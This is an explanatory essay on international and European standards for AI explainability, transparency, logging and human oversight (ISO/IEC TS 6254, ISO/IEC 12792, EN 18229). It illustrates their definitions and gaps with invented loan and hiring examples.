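An *explanation* is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. An *interpretation* is a person's understanding of a rationale or justification, which they can reach without receiving an explanation. For example, an analyst might look at a chart of the bank's decisions and notice that people with two missed payments rarely get a loan. ISO/IEC also counts methods that make this possible as explainability methods.

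Both kinds of information count under Clause 5, which states that "Reasons are rationales or justifications". If the bank sent Nadia the rent argument, that would therefore be an explanation under TS 6254. A company could call a system explainable in this sense without knowing why the system had made any of its decisions.

There is a case for including justifications. A judge's written opinion has to show that the law supports the ruling, but it isn't expected to record what the judge was thinking. If the bank's policy really does rule out the loan, Nadia has learned something true and relevant. But clause 5 gives three examples of what explainability helps to achieve, and two of them need a rationale: identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that the system decided for the right reasons. The rent argument can't help with either, because it contains no information about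 what the model did. It could help with the third, strengthening confidence in the system, but that confidence would be misplaced.

### How "correctly" dropped out of the definition

Twenty-one people from companies, government, civil society and universities met at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 11 January 2023 to discuss the drafts of TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792. According to AI Standards Hub's *Event review*, two experts working on the drafts, Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, guided the session.

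AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records definitions that participants proposed. For algorithms, they defined explainability as an AI system's capability "to correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" in a timely manner. They defined transparency as the availability of information that is, among other things, "faithful". They debated whether "truthful" would be better, and one participant later argued that "truthful" would put a greater burden on whoever supplies the information.

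The final definitions contain neither "correctly" nor "faithful". They now define explainability as a property that enables an audience to comprehend reasons, without specifying how those reasons must relate to the process inside the system. The new wording is also usefully broader. The system no longer has to produce the reasons itself, so an outside analyst with a good visualisation tool can make it more explainable. The committee's reasons for the change are not public.

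The final text also omits some of the workshop's other proposals. Participants wanted separate definitions of explainability and interpretability, and another definition for policy purposes, under which teaching non-specialists the basics of algorithms could count towards explainability. The final text does not distinguish between the two terms and excludes AI literacy. A March 2025 draft with visible corrections (ISO/IEC, 2025) nevertheless adds "and interpretability" to the title.

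The introduction changed too. In the committee draft, the overall goal of explainability was to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and it would help users decide how much to "trust" them. In the published text, the goal is to "evaluate" trustworthiness, and users decide how much to "rely on" a system. The new wording is better because a good explanation may reveal that a system isn't trustworthy.

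Schneeberger (2023) found a "confusion of languages" in definitions of explainable AI across law, science and standards, and warned that efforts to write definitions often had too little scientific representation. TS 6254 adds another, fairly precise set of definitions. Few other texts have separate terms for the reasons a system used and the reasons that would have been good enough.

### Testing an explanation against decisions

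A *local* explanation describes how a model determined a single prediction, such as Nadia's sum of 46 points. A *global* explanation describes how the model determines its predictions in general. The bank could give a global explanation by publishing the whole scorecard, or a rougher one by telling people that it usually refuses anyone who spends more than 40% of their income on debts. Under a strict reading of these definitions, the rent argument is neither local nor global, because it doesn't describe how the model determined anything. Both definitions seem to assume a rationale, which the definition of an explanation doesn't.

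ISO/IEC use *behavioural accuracy* for the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. The bank could test this with 200 past applications, of which the model approved 120 and refused 80. A clerk who has never seen the model's decisions applies each explanation to every application, and the bank counts how often the results agree. With invented but plausible numbers, the test might come out like this:

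| Explanation that the clerk applies | Refusals matched (of 80) | Approvals matched (of 120) | Behavioural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full scorecard | 80 | 120 | 100% |
| "Refuse if debts and rent exceed 60% of income" | 72 | 108 | 90% |
| "Refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" | 60 | 110 | 85% |

The rent rule does better than the debt rule, even though the model uses debts and not rent. This can easily happen, because people with high rents may miss more payments, which the model penalises. A high score therefore shows that an explanation predicts the model's decisions on this sample, but not that it describes how the model reached them. The percentage also needs a baseline, because a clerk who approved everybody would agree with the model 60% of the time.

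The definition contains no formula, minimum score or rule for choosing the test cases. ISO and IEC may say more in clause 7, which has about two pages on evaluating "the explainability component", but that text is not free.

*Simulatability* is people's ability to work out the output in their heads by applying the criteria to the information they have. Anyone can do Nadia's sum, but nobody could mentally work through a scorecard with 300 factors, even though it would still predict every decision perfectly. In the online discussion after the workshop, one contributor wanted to call a model interpretable only if experts could predict its outputs fairly easily. Smith promised to pass this on but suspected that the committee's experts would not accept it in all cases, because understanding an explanation differs from anticipating a prediction. The published text defines simulatability separately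 and does not make it a condition of explainability.

### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

Engineers use "black box" for two different problems, which TS 6254 names separately. A *closed box* is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is a system or model without intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its criteria and decision process cannot be understood from its structure or content.

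If the bank put its scorecard behind a website that returned only "approved" or "refused", the model would be closed but not opaque. A large neural network whose developer has published all the weights is opaque even though it isn't closed. A commercial chatbot is usually both. An auditor can deal with a closed model by demanding access, but access alone doesn't help much if the model is opaque. This is why the note on intrinsic interpretability specifies that people must be able to understand the information as well as obtain it.

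The note qualifies its example of millions of parameters with "usually", and there is no threshold for how many are too many. Unlike the definition of explainability, the definition of intrinsic interpretability doesn't name an audience. TS 6254 leaves unclear whether a decision tree with 200 branches counts as intrinsically interpretable if a statistician can understand it but a loan officer can't.

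### What each audience wants

Clause 6 describes the people who might want an explanation, using roles from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard. They include users, developers, providers of products, services, platforms and data, system integrators, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects, policy makers, regulators and other authorities. ISO/IEC concede that these categories overlap and are not comprehensive. This partly answers Winikoff and colleagues' complaint about IEEE 7001 that people move between roles.

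The free sample has the most detail on users. They want to know that the system's decisions are appropriate and that relying on it will not harm anyone. They may be reluctant to deal with a machine that seems less capable than a person, and may want to be able to intervene. They may also have to defend what they did on the system's advice. One example is a judge with an automated tool that scores the risk of releasing defendants on bail. She needs a general understanding of how the tool works before she uses it, and she needs to know how far to rely on the score in a particular case. A doctor may want to know why a diagnostic tool has suggested an unusual diagnosis before deciding whether to overrule it.

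Users may also want to learn about the world from a model. ISO/IEC TS 6254 mentions a biologist who might discover new causes of known illnesses this way. This requires caution, because a rationale identifies what affected the model's decision, which may differ from what makes people ill.

The free part of TS 6254 shows only the headings for evaluators, auditors and regulators. These share page 8 with the headings for five other roles, so each group can get only a few lines. Their needs follow fairly clearly from the definitions. Suppose Nadia's bank had also given its model her postcode, and the model deducted points for it. An auditor who suspected discrimination would need a complete rationale. Neither the rent argument nor a true statement about her debts would help. A regulator who receives explanations from a bank as evidence of compliance should ask whether they are rationales or justifications,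 because TS 6254 uses "explanation" for both.

Evaluators will probably find more in clause 7, which has about three pages on verification and validation. That part has separate headings for evaluating the explainability component and for using explainability in evaluation. An evaluator at the bank might check whether the letters to applicants are accurate, and might also use explanations of individual decisions to find faults in the model.

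ISO/IEC TS 6254 has a more specific category for Nadia than IEEE 7001, which would presumably class her as a member of the public. It gives "an end user applying for a loan" as an example of someone who uses an AI system. It also has a separate heading for AI subjects, which may fit her better if a loan officer operates the model and she only receives the result.

### Comprehension over faithfulness

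ISO/IEC TS 6254 compares developers with end users to show why audiences need different explanations. Developers can change the system, so they benefit from explanations of its inner workings or of how it was built. End users may find such explanations incomprehensible. If they want to do something about a decision, it is more useful to emphasise what they can understand and control. Several influential paths often lead from an input to an output, and an explanation can pick out the inputs that the end user can change. According to ISO/IEC, such an explanation can put people's comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to what happens inside the system.

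Nadia might receive this explanation: "If your debt payments had been 31% of your income instead of 45%, we would have approved the loan." It is correct, since her score would have been exactly 60. It leaves out her missed payment, her time in the job and all of the arithmetic. But it is better for her purposes than the scorecard, because she can pay off some of her debts, while she can't undo the missed payment.

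The argument is stronger for a large neural network. A complete account of the computation would be useless to Nadia, and any explanation short enough for her to read must leave most of it out, so it makes sense to choose what to keep based on what she needs.

Research on explanation tools had already begun to consider the audience. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) classifies explanation methods by what their recipients need and uses a bank as an example. A loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation to approve Alice can look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know why and what he could do to succeed next time. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a toolkit from IBM Research, adds a data scientist, who may want to understand how the whole model behaves. For the customer, the toolkit offers the contrastive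 explanations method (CEM), which looks for the differences that would have changed the result. Two of the five abbreviations listed in TS 6254 are for CEM and a variant of it, so the drafters evidently knew this work.

The case is convincing as long as the explanation is right about what the person can do. Suppose the bank sends Nadia the rent argument instead. She moves to a cheaper flat and cuts her rent to 14% of her income, which brings her debts and rent to 59%, just below the limit. She applies again, but she still scores 46 and the bank refuses her. She understood the explanation and could act on it, but it was useless to her.

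The applicant needs an explanation that correctly predicts how the decision would change if her circumstances did, even if it isn't faithful to every step inside the model. The bank could check this with a kind of behavioural accuracy test, changing the relevant facts in past applications and running the model again. Clause 6 does not require this. It allows a trade between comprehension and faithfulness without setting a minimum for either, although researchers have repeatedly found explanations that inaccurately describe what happened inside a model.

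The passage also assumes that end users mainly want a different result next time, but some want to challenge the result they have. If the model deducted points for Nadia's postcode, the sentence about her debts could still be true, and she would never find out about the postcode. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs the same information as an auditor, even though TS 6254 puts them in different categories.

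### Explainability from inception to retirement

Clause 7 covers eight stages in the life of an AI system: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Its text is not free, but the headings show that, for development, evaluation and deployment, ISO and IEC treat explainability both as a component to build and as a tool for the rest of the work.

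For Nadia's bank, this would mean deciding at inception, before choosing a model, who will need explanations. If the bank wants every applicant to be able to check her score, it may prefer a scorecard to a neural network. During development, engineers might discover from explanations that the model relies on a data-entry error. After every change to the weights, the bank would have to check its letters again. If it raised the penalty for a missed payment from 15 points to 20, it would no longer be enough for Nadia to reduce her debts to 31% of her income.

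The sections on deployment and the next three stages all begin on the same page, so the guidance on keeping explanations correct once a system is in use must be brief. This looks like a weakness for systems that developers update every few weeks.

### Choosing an explanation

Organisations can use the taxonomy in Clause 8 to describe the explanation they need before they look for a method. The definitions under its headings are not free to read, so the last column of this table illustrates the kind of choice each group seems to involve.

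| Group | Headings in clause 8 | A choice for Nadia's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation needs | Audience's expertise, activity the explanation is for, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path, implicit or explicit | Give her all the factors, or only the one she can change? |
| Forms | Numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive exploration | Send a letter, or offer a web page where she can try different debt levels? |
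| Technical approaches | Empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven | Keep the scorecard, or use a neural network and explain it afterwards? |
| Technical constraints | Genericity, transparency requirements, display requirements | Will the method work on the next model, and does it need access to the weights? |

Completeness and depth are separate headings, which makes sense because the bank could tell Nadia about every factor without giving any weights, or explain in detail how it treats debts and mention nothing else. Annex B has about ten pages illustrating the properties of particular methods, which should help readers compare their needs with the methods available.

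At a webinar in December 2022, Aufrant presented the working draft as a survey of existing methods and a taxonomy of their properties. According to AI Standards Hub, she gave examples of explanations for AI specialists, domain experts and laypeople. The published taxonomy puts the audience's expertise first among explanation needs.

### Five families of methods

Clause 9 is the longest in the document, at about 25 pages, and again only its headings are public. Many of the terms in the headings are common in machine learning, so their general meaning is clear without the text.

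*Empirical analysis* means studying a system's performance in detail. The bank could calculate error rates separately for young and old applicants, go through the loans the model got wrong, or build a test set of applicants who differ only in their time at work. It also includes ablation, in which an engineer removes part of a system and observes what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also ablate components inside a network.

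*Post hoc methods* get the most space, about nine pages, divided into local methods, such as CEM, and global methods. They suit opaque models because the analysis can begin after training, but ISO/IEC point out that they also work on other models.

*Inherently interpretable components* are parts of a system that people can understand directly. The headings divide them into legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge. Nadia's scorecard is presumably legible, and a program that applied the bank's written lending rules would contain explicit knowledge.

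*Architecture- and task-driven methods* build explainability into the design of a system or the task it performs. A designer can choose informative input features, split the work into steps that people can inspect, or make the system return more than a bare decision. The definition of a rationale matters for two neighbouring headings. In "rationale-based processing", the system presumably works out a rationale and then bases its decision on it. In "rationale generation as auxiliary output", it produces the rationale alongside the decision, which does not guarantee that the decision depended on the rationale. Unless someone shows that it did, the text is at best a justification under TS 6254's own definitions, even though the heading calls it a rationale.

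*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* describes a method of this general type. If past loan officers wrote down the reasons for their decisions, developers can train a system on both, and it will then explain new cases in the loan officers' terms. The current loan officer should find these explanations easy to read, but they may not reflect how the model reached its decisions. The same is true when a chatbot explains its own answers.

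The last family, *data explanation*, gets less than a page and has no counterpart among the technical approaches in clause 8. It might matter if, for example, the bank trained its model on loans from a recession, because the training data may then be the best explanation of why the model is so strict about debts. The introduction excludes some related tools from the document, including data analytics and fairness frameworks, although these can also help people understand a system.

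### What can go wrong with a good explanation

Annex C covers concerns and limitations in about four pages. The published table of contents gives only the annex's title, but the March 2025 draft lists its subheadings. The annex published six months later is similar in length to the draft version.

Four of the subheadings concern human cognitive biases: confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and "abhor a vacuum". The last presumably refers to people's tendency to fill gaps in an explanation with guesses. Nadia might read in her letter that her debts counted against her and conclude that nothing else did. Her loan officer might already believe that people with debts are irresponsible and take the same letter as proof.

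Another part deals with excessive persuasion, including how its effects vary with people's expertise. This concern applies to the passage on comprehension and faithfulness. The rent argument is clear, sensible and consistent with the bank's policy, so Nadia is likely to believe it. A bank that chose explanations based on customer satisfaction ratings could end up preferring persuasive ones to accurate ones without intending to mislead anyone.

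The draft also has headings on security and privacy and on communication, which includes information overload and ease of use. Security could be a problem for the bank. If applicants can ask how different debts or a different job history would affect the decision, a competitor could reconstruct the scorecard by asking enough questions, and a fraudster could learn what to put on the form.

Clause 5 makes the discussion of stakeholders' objectives subject to these concerns, so readers should consider the permission to favour comprehension together with the warning about persuasion. But the warning is in Annex C, which is informative, so an organisation can ignore it.

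### Whether TS 6254 contains any requirement

In the freely available part of ISO/IEC TS 6254, the word "shall" occurs only in the foreword, where ISO and IEC disclaim responsibility for identifying patents. Elsewhere the text uses "can" and, in one place, "are advised" in reference to users. The only normative reference is to the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, so the specification mostly requires people to use terms correctly.

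The document's scope offers only guidance, so a "shall" would be out of place in the later clauses, though one could still appear there. The scope in the original proposal, still online as BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, was also limited to "recommendations". National bodies treat the result as less than a full standard. Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) has the status "DS-information", and the German listing of ISO/IEC (2025) classes the document as a pre-standard. In the United States, INCITS (2026) adopted the text without changes, so it has no more force there.

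BSI's publicity for the document, *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), correctly describes it as guidance, but also quotes a BSI director who calls it a vital framework "to ensure AI decisions can be understood, scrutinized, and trusted", which guidance can't do. BSI also titles the document *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*, although clause 5 explicitly excludes transparency from the document's subject.

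Buyers can still use the definitions in contracts. A bank buying a model could require the supplier to provide a rationale, as TS 6254 defines it, for every refusal, and explanations that reach a behavioural accuracy of 95% on the bank's own applications. The bank would have to choose the percentage and design the test. It would also have to word the contract carefully, because if it asked only for an "explanation", the supplier could send Nadia the rent argument.

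## ISO/IEC 12792 and the European drafts: transparency as information disclosed

Under the ISO and IEC definition, a company makes an AI system transparent by giving people suitable information about it. The reason for a particular decision is only one of the things they might want to know, so a system can be transparent even if the company explains none of its decisions. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that a company could disclose. CEN and CENELEC are drafting the EN 18229 series, which would make some disclosures compulsory for anyone who claims conformity.

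### Made available, communicated or received

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, defines a system as transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of the taxonomy, repeats this definition. The information can concern the system's features, limitations, data or design choices.

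This definition is much broader than the one in IEEE 7001, which covers only information relevant to the causes of a system's actions. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the water a data centre used to train a hiring model is a possible transparency item, although it has nothing to do with why the model rejected an applicant. The definition is also easier to satisfy than TS 6254's definition of explainability, because nobody has to understand the information.

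TS 6254 uses "communicated" where ISO/IEC 22989 uses "made available". Suppose a software company sells employers a model that ranks job applicants, puts a 60-page description of it on its customer portal and never tells anyone the description is there. The company has made the information available but hasn't communicated it to anyone, and the applicants can't log in to read it. ISO/IEC 12792 uses "communicated" in its definition of an organisation's transparency, which concerns the organisation's activities and decisions. In its introduction, stakeholders "receive" relevant information (ISO/IEC, 2025). These differences could matter in a dispute, so an employer who wants transparency in a contract should specify who has to deliver what to whom.

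### Four levels of information

SC 42 and JTC 21 prepared ISO/IEC 12792 together. The draft's goals included improving trust, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DIS 12792*. The published text refers to "trustworthiness" instead, a change much like the one in TS 6254. Members of CEN and CENELEC had until May 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

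The free sample covers the definitions and most of the overview in clause 5. Only the headings and a few cross-references are public for the clauses that contain the taxonomy, but they show fairly well what belongs at each of the four levels.

The *context* level (clause 7) covers the system's surroundings, with headings for labour practices, consumer needs and the environment. The standard defines three environmental measures: carbon footprint, water footprint and power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A centre that uses 12 gigawatt-hours, 10 of them in its computing equipment, has a power usage effectiveness of 1.2.

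The *system* level (clause 8) covers the product as a whole. A supplier can describe the product's intended purposes, capabilities and limitations, and say which uses it recommends or rules out. Other headings cover inputs and outputs, logging, programming interfaces, risk management, testing, measurements during operation and comparison with alternative systems.

The *model* level (clause 9) covers internal functioning. Its headings include the type of technology, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the computing hardware and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a network). Another heading covers models in "evolutive" systems, whose behaviour can change without any action by the developer, for example because they learn from users' feedback.

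The *dataset* level (clause 10) is separate because several AI systems can use the same dataset. It covers where the data came from and who paid for it, which language varieties it contains, its biases and limitations, how people prepared it, and who maintains it.

A company can also cite someone else's documentation. For example, if it builds a product on an open-source general-purpose model, it can cite the model's clause 9 file, write its own clause 8 file for the product, and leave out the original developer's remarks about uses irrelevant to the product. This saves a lot of work, since many companies build on the same few models, but any gap in the model's file carries over into every product that relies on it.

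The taxonomy doesn't determine which items each person should receive. Serwano, in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, described the draft as a starting point for further work on AI transparency, and the published introduction also expresses the hope that more specific standards will build on it. DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for working out transparency requirements. It begins with eight questions, including what information to provide, why, to whom and at which stage of the system's life. It also includes worked examples, one of them a skin-diagnosis app, and a template for an "AI system card", a short structured description of a system.

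### Access to internal elements

The system level includes about a page of text under the heading "Access to internal elements". Source code is one such element, since clause 5 refers to this page when it discusses releasing code. The heading presumably covers what outsiders can inspect, while clause 9 covers what the supplier writes about the model.

Clause 9 is about five pages long, while the clauses for the other three levels are about eight pages each. It has only a few lines each on the algorithm, the type of technology and the building procedure. Most of its headings are about how a developer made the model. An engineer who knows a neural network's type, training procedure and hyperparameters could build a similar one but would not know what the original had learned.

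The closest heading is "Features extracted from input data". ISO and IEC define a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, such as an applicant's years of experience. According to a note, feature representations are "designed to contain all useful information". This description fits features that engineers choose better than those that a network develops during training.

### What a company may leave out

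Every item of information in ISO/IEC 12792 is optional, though the standard treats each as useful in at least some cases. CEN-CENELEC give several reasons for omitting an item. A supplier need not release source code that includes proprietary code. A contract may prevent the supplier from naming a dataset's funder, and publishing what data labellers earned could invade their privacy. Some items don't apply. For example, the first system of its kind has no alternative to compare it with, and a dataset of elderly women with a speech disorder isn't meant to represent the whole population.

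The broadest limit on disclosure is that an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each item and define the level of transparency that its use case needs. The standard mentions disclosures that would harm individuals or society, or would break a law or contract, but only as examples, so an organisation could presumably count its own commercial costs too. This would let a supplier decide for itself whether to publish an embarrassing test result.

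The freely available text also does not require suppliers to list what they omit. By contrast, in IEEE's vacuum-cleaner example, nextVac had to justify every level it skipped. A reader of a 12792 disclosure may not be able to tell whether a missing item was irrelevant, secret or never checked.

### A sample disclosure for a hiring model

Halden, an invented company, sells supermarkets a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Employers normally interview applicants who score at least 70. A short disclosure under the headings of ISO/IEC 12792 might look like this:

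| Level | Heading | Halden's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | Recruiters make the final choice; two client companies have cut their recruitment teams |
| Context | Environment | Training by Halden emitted about 40 kg of CO₂ equivalent; the base model's developer reports its own figure |
| System | Intended purposes | Ranking applications for shop-floor and store-manager jobs |
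| System | Precluded uses | Promotions, dismissals, jobs outside retail, CVs not in English |
| System | Functional limitations | Unreliable for CVs of fewer than 150 words |
| System | Logging and storing | Time, model version, application and score, kept for two years |
| System | Access to internal elements | Code and weights withheld as proprietary; auditors can submit test applications |
| System | Quality and performance | Of the test applicants whom recruiters had invited, 492 of 600 men (82%) and 284 of 400 women (71%) scored at least 70 |
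| Model | Dependence on other models | An open-source language model converts the CV into numbers; see its developer's file |
| Model | Features | Years in retail, longest job, gaps in employment, CV text |
| Model | Procedure for building the model | Trained to predict whether a recruiter would invite the applicant |
| Dataset | Provenance | 48,000 applications to six supermarket chains, 2019–2024 |
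| Dataset | Biases and limitations | 64% of applicants were men; past invitations reflect recruiters' preferences |
| Dataset | Preparation | Names, photographs and dates of birth removed |

The row on performance is probably the most useful for anyone worried about discrimination. If Halden had reported only that the system found 776 of the 1,000 applicants whom recruiters had invited, or about 78%, no reader would have noticed the difference between men and women. RAi UK's *Transparency Toolkit version 1.1* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an organisation that wants transparency to reduce gender bias in hiring may need to reveal performance data by gender.

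The disclosure doesn't settle whether a gap of 11 percentage points is acceptable. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, prEN 18283, on how to test for bias and what counts as fair. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for comment in October, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

### The case for disclosure

Halden could fill in the same headings for a points-based scorecard, a neural network or a technology not yet invented, and it doesn't have to wait for researchers to find out how large networks work. That makes disclosure a practical basis for a standard that covers every kind of organisation and application. IEEE's working group would have had an easier task if it had limited its standard to disclosure.

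An auditor can also check many of the entries. She can submit test applications and see whether the 11-point gap reappears, compare the logs with the stated retention period, and read the contracts with the six supermarket chains. The standard defines a *digital fingerprint*, a sequence of bits that changes if anyone modifies a document. If each dataset had a fingerprint, she could confirm that the file Halden shows her is the file it used for training. An explanation such as "your application scored low because of your short time in retail" is usually harder to check, because somebody first has to establish what happened inside the model.

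Information about an algorithm's results can be enough for a regulator to act on. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job adverts discriminated, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. The evidence Napolitano describes is a striking gender gap in who saw the adverts, not an account of how the algorithm worked. If platforms had to publish such figures, campaigners would not need to collect them themselves.

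Buyers often don't need more than this either. A supermarket manager deciding whether to use Halden's product mainly wants to know what it is for, how well it works and when it fails.

All this depends on auditors testing whether the entries are true. If they only check that each heading has an entry, Halden could write "no known limitations" and pass.

### What a complete file leaves unexplained

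Marta applies for a job as a store manager and scores 58. Halden's disclosure contains the features, the data and the average results, but she can't work out from it why she scored 58, or whether she would have reached 70 without the two years she spent caring for her father.

Halden itself may not know why women do worse. The model might penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among women. The underlying language model might convert women's CVs into less favourable numbers even without names, perhaps because of the clubs and schools they mention. Or the system might reproduce the recruiters' past preferences in a way nobody has identified. Halden would have to drop a feature in the first case, replace the language model in the second and rethink its training data in the third. The disclosure is consistent with all three explanations, and no heading in the taxonomy specifically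 covers an analysis of causes.

Even a complete file wouldn't determine Marta's score. If Halden retrained its model from a different random starting point, with the same data, algorithm and hyperparameters, everything in the table above would still be correct and the average results might barely change. But Marta might now score 71, because two models that perform equally well overall can disagree about individuals.

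Some other documents define transparency in ways that give this problem more weight. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, limits transparency to an application's internal processes, specifically its machine-learning model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, classes a system as low in transparency if outsiders have trouble inspecting its internal workings. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, quotes the ISO/IEC technical report TR 29119-11, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". Halden withholds its code and weights, so it would do poorly under all three definitions, even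 if it filled in every heading.

The assessment catalogue also says that transparency in its sense is only marginal in many applications. That seems right for a music recommender, where a listener loses little if nobody can explain a bad suggestion, but it is much less convincing for hiring. Disclosure is worth requiring in both cases, but decisions about people's jobs also need some way to find out what caused a result.

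### How one European draft became three

One might expect the European drafts to add this, because the AI Act, the law they support, concerns more than the delivery of information. VDE quotes the Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a supermarket, and a *provider* is one that develops the system or puts it on the market, such as Halden.

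JTC 21 began with a single document, a general "AI trustworthiness framework" that CEN-CENELEC planned in March 2024. It was to contain high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular sectors. National experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024 and had until 10 December to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

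The committee then split the framework into two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight all in Part 1. Older documents cite this version. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, lists it that way, and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, revised on 10 December 2025, still cited the combined Part 1.

By March 2026 the committee was dividing Part 1 as well. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* records a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight", approved as a project on 11 March. Part 1 went to public enquiry on 28 May, covering only logging. The German project for CEN-CENELEC's Part 3 began the next day, but by then Part 3 covered only human oversight. Transparency moved to Part 2. The German project page for CEN-CENELEC's Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a scope that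 mentions only transparency.

None of these entries includes a reason for the changes, which allowed the committee to send out the logging draft before settling what to require on transparency. Following the process means piecing it together from Serbian, Spanish and German web pages, which lends some support to the European Ombudsman's call for more openness.

### Part 1: logging

More of the text is public for Part 1 than for the other two parts. Under CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a provider must design its system so that the system can automatically record events throughout its life. An event is a change in the system's state or circumstances, or an expected change that doesn't happen, such as no score appearing after Marta submitted her application.

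Every system's logs must help people identify situations in which the system could present a risk or has changed in ways that its original assessment did not foresee. They must also help the provider monitor the product after its release and let deployers monitor its operation. Systems that use faces or other biometric data to recognise people at a distance have extra requirements, including records of who reviewed the results.

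The provider must also choose a suitable level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could matter in hiring, where a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until long afterwards.

Traceability, however, has a limited meaning here. A note defines it as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. For Marta's application, the log would have to show, for example, that version 3.2 scored it at 58 on 4 March and that the job was in retail. An investigator could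 confirm that the product worked as sold, but could not tell why the score was 58. At level 4 of the IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators, the log would include the reasons for decisions, but the contents list of Part 1 has no heading for them.

Part 1 also cites ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft on AI system logging, as a normative reference. This division seems sensible because ISO/IEC 24970 can cover logging for a worldwide market, while Part 1 adds what European law requires, such as records of substantial modifications and of events relevant to monitoring after release.

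### Part 3: human oversight

Part 3 has the only published heading in the series about interpreting outputs. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's draft lists a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with one subclause on support for the people designated to oversee the system and another on training material for them. Together, the subclauses take up less than a page and a half.

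The text of the clause is not public, and its title could cover different kinds of support for interpretation. The support could be a leaflet for Halden's customers stating that scores below 70 usually mean no interview, or a screen listing the factors behind Marta's 58 points. The leaflet would not explain any decision. Either would be for the supermarket's recruiter, so Marta would benefit only if the recruiter passed the information on.

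Most of the draft concerns supervision and intervention. It distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also sets functional requirements for letting a person disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. A recruiter could use these functions without any explanation of a score, but she would have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

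Part 3 also has one subclause on awareness of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, and another on testing for it. The provision behind Part 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency and to understand the system's capacities and limitations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates assessments ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific context. Awareness alone is easy to certify, since a checklist item might be that the overseer "has been made aware" of the bias. A test could instead involve giving recruiters twenty applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. The heading on testing suggests that Part 3 goes beyond a checklist, though perhaps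 not as far as such an experiment.

### Part 2: transparency

Less information is public about the part devoted to transparency than about the other parts. The scope listed for CEN-CENELEC's draft doesn't mention explanations or interpretation, but a scope this short might not mention them even if the draft covers them.

The Act's requirements for instructions for use give some idea of what Part 2 will have to cover. According to VDE, these instructions must include the provider's identity; the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations; any changes planned in advance; human oversight measures; hardware and maintenance needs; and logging. Halden's sample disclosure already covers several of these. A provider could therefore reuse much of a 12792 file for Part 2, and the main difference would be that it could no longer omit the compulsory items.

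VDE also says that explainability supports transparency by making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers. It is unclear whether Part 2 will require this. The committee could require providers to explain individual outputs, or decide that deployers can interpret an output well enough if they know what the score means and how often it is wrong. Halden already has the information it would need for the second option.

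### Status in December 2026

| Part | Latest public stage | Interpretation or explanation of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, logging | Enquiry began 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 | No heading for either; logs show how the system was functioning |
| 2, transparency | In development; German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 | Not mentioned in the scope |
| 3, human oversight | UK draft issued 30 July 2026; German enquiry closed 7 October | One clause on interpretation, for designated overseers |

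The draft of Part 2 could appear sooner than its date suggests. The German edition of Part 3 is dated September, but DIN (2026) published it on 7 August, around the time BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) came out in Britain. If Part 2 follows the same pattern, its January edition would come out in December.

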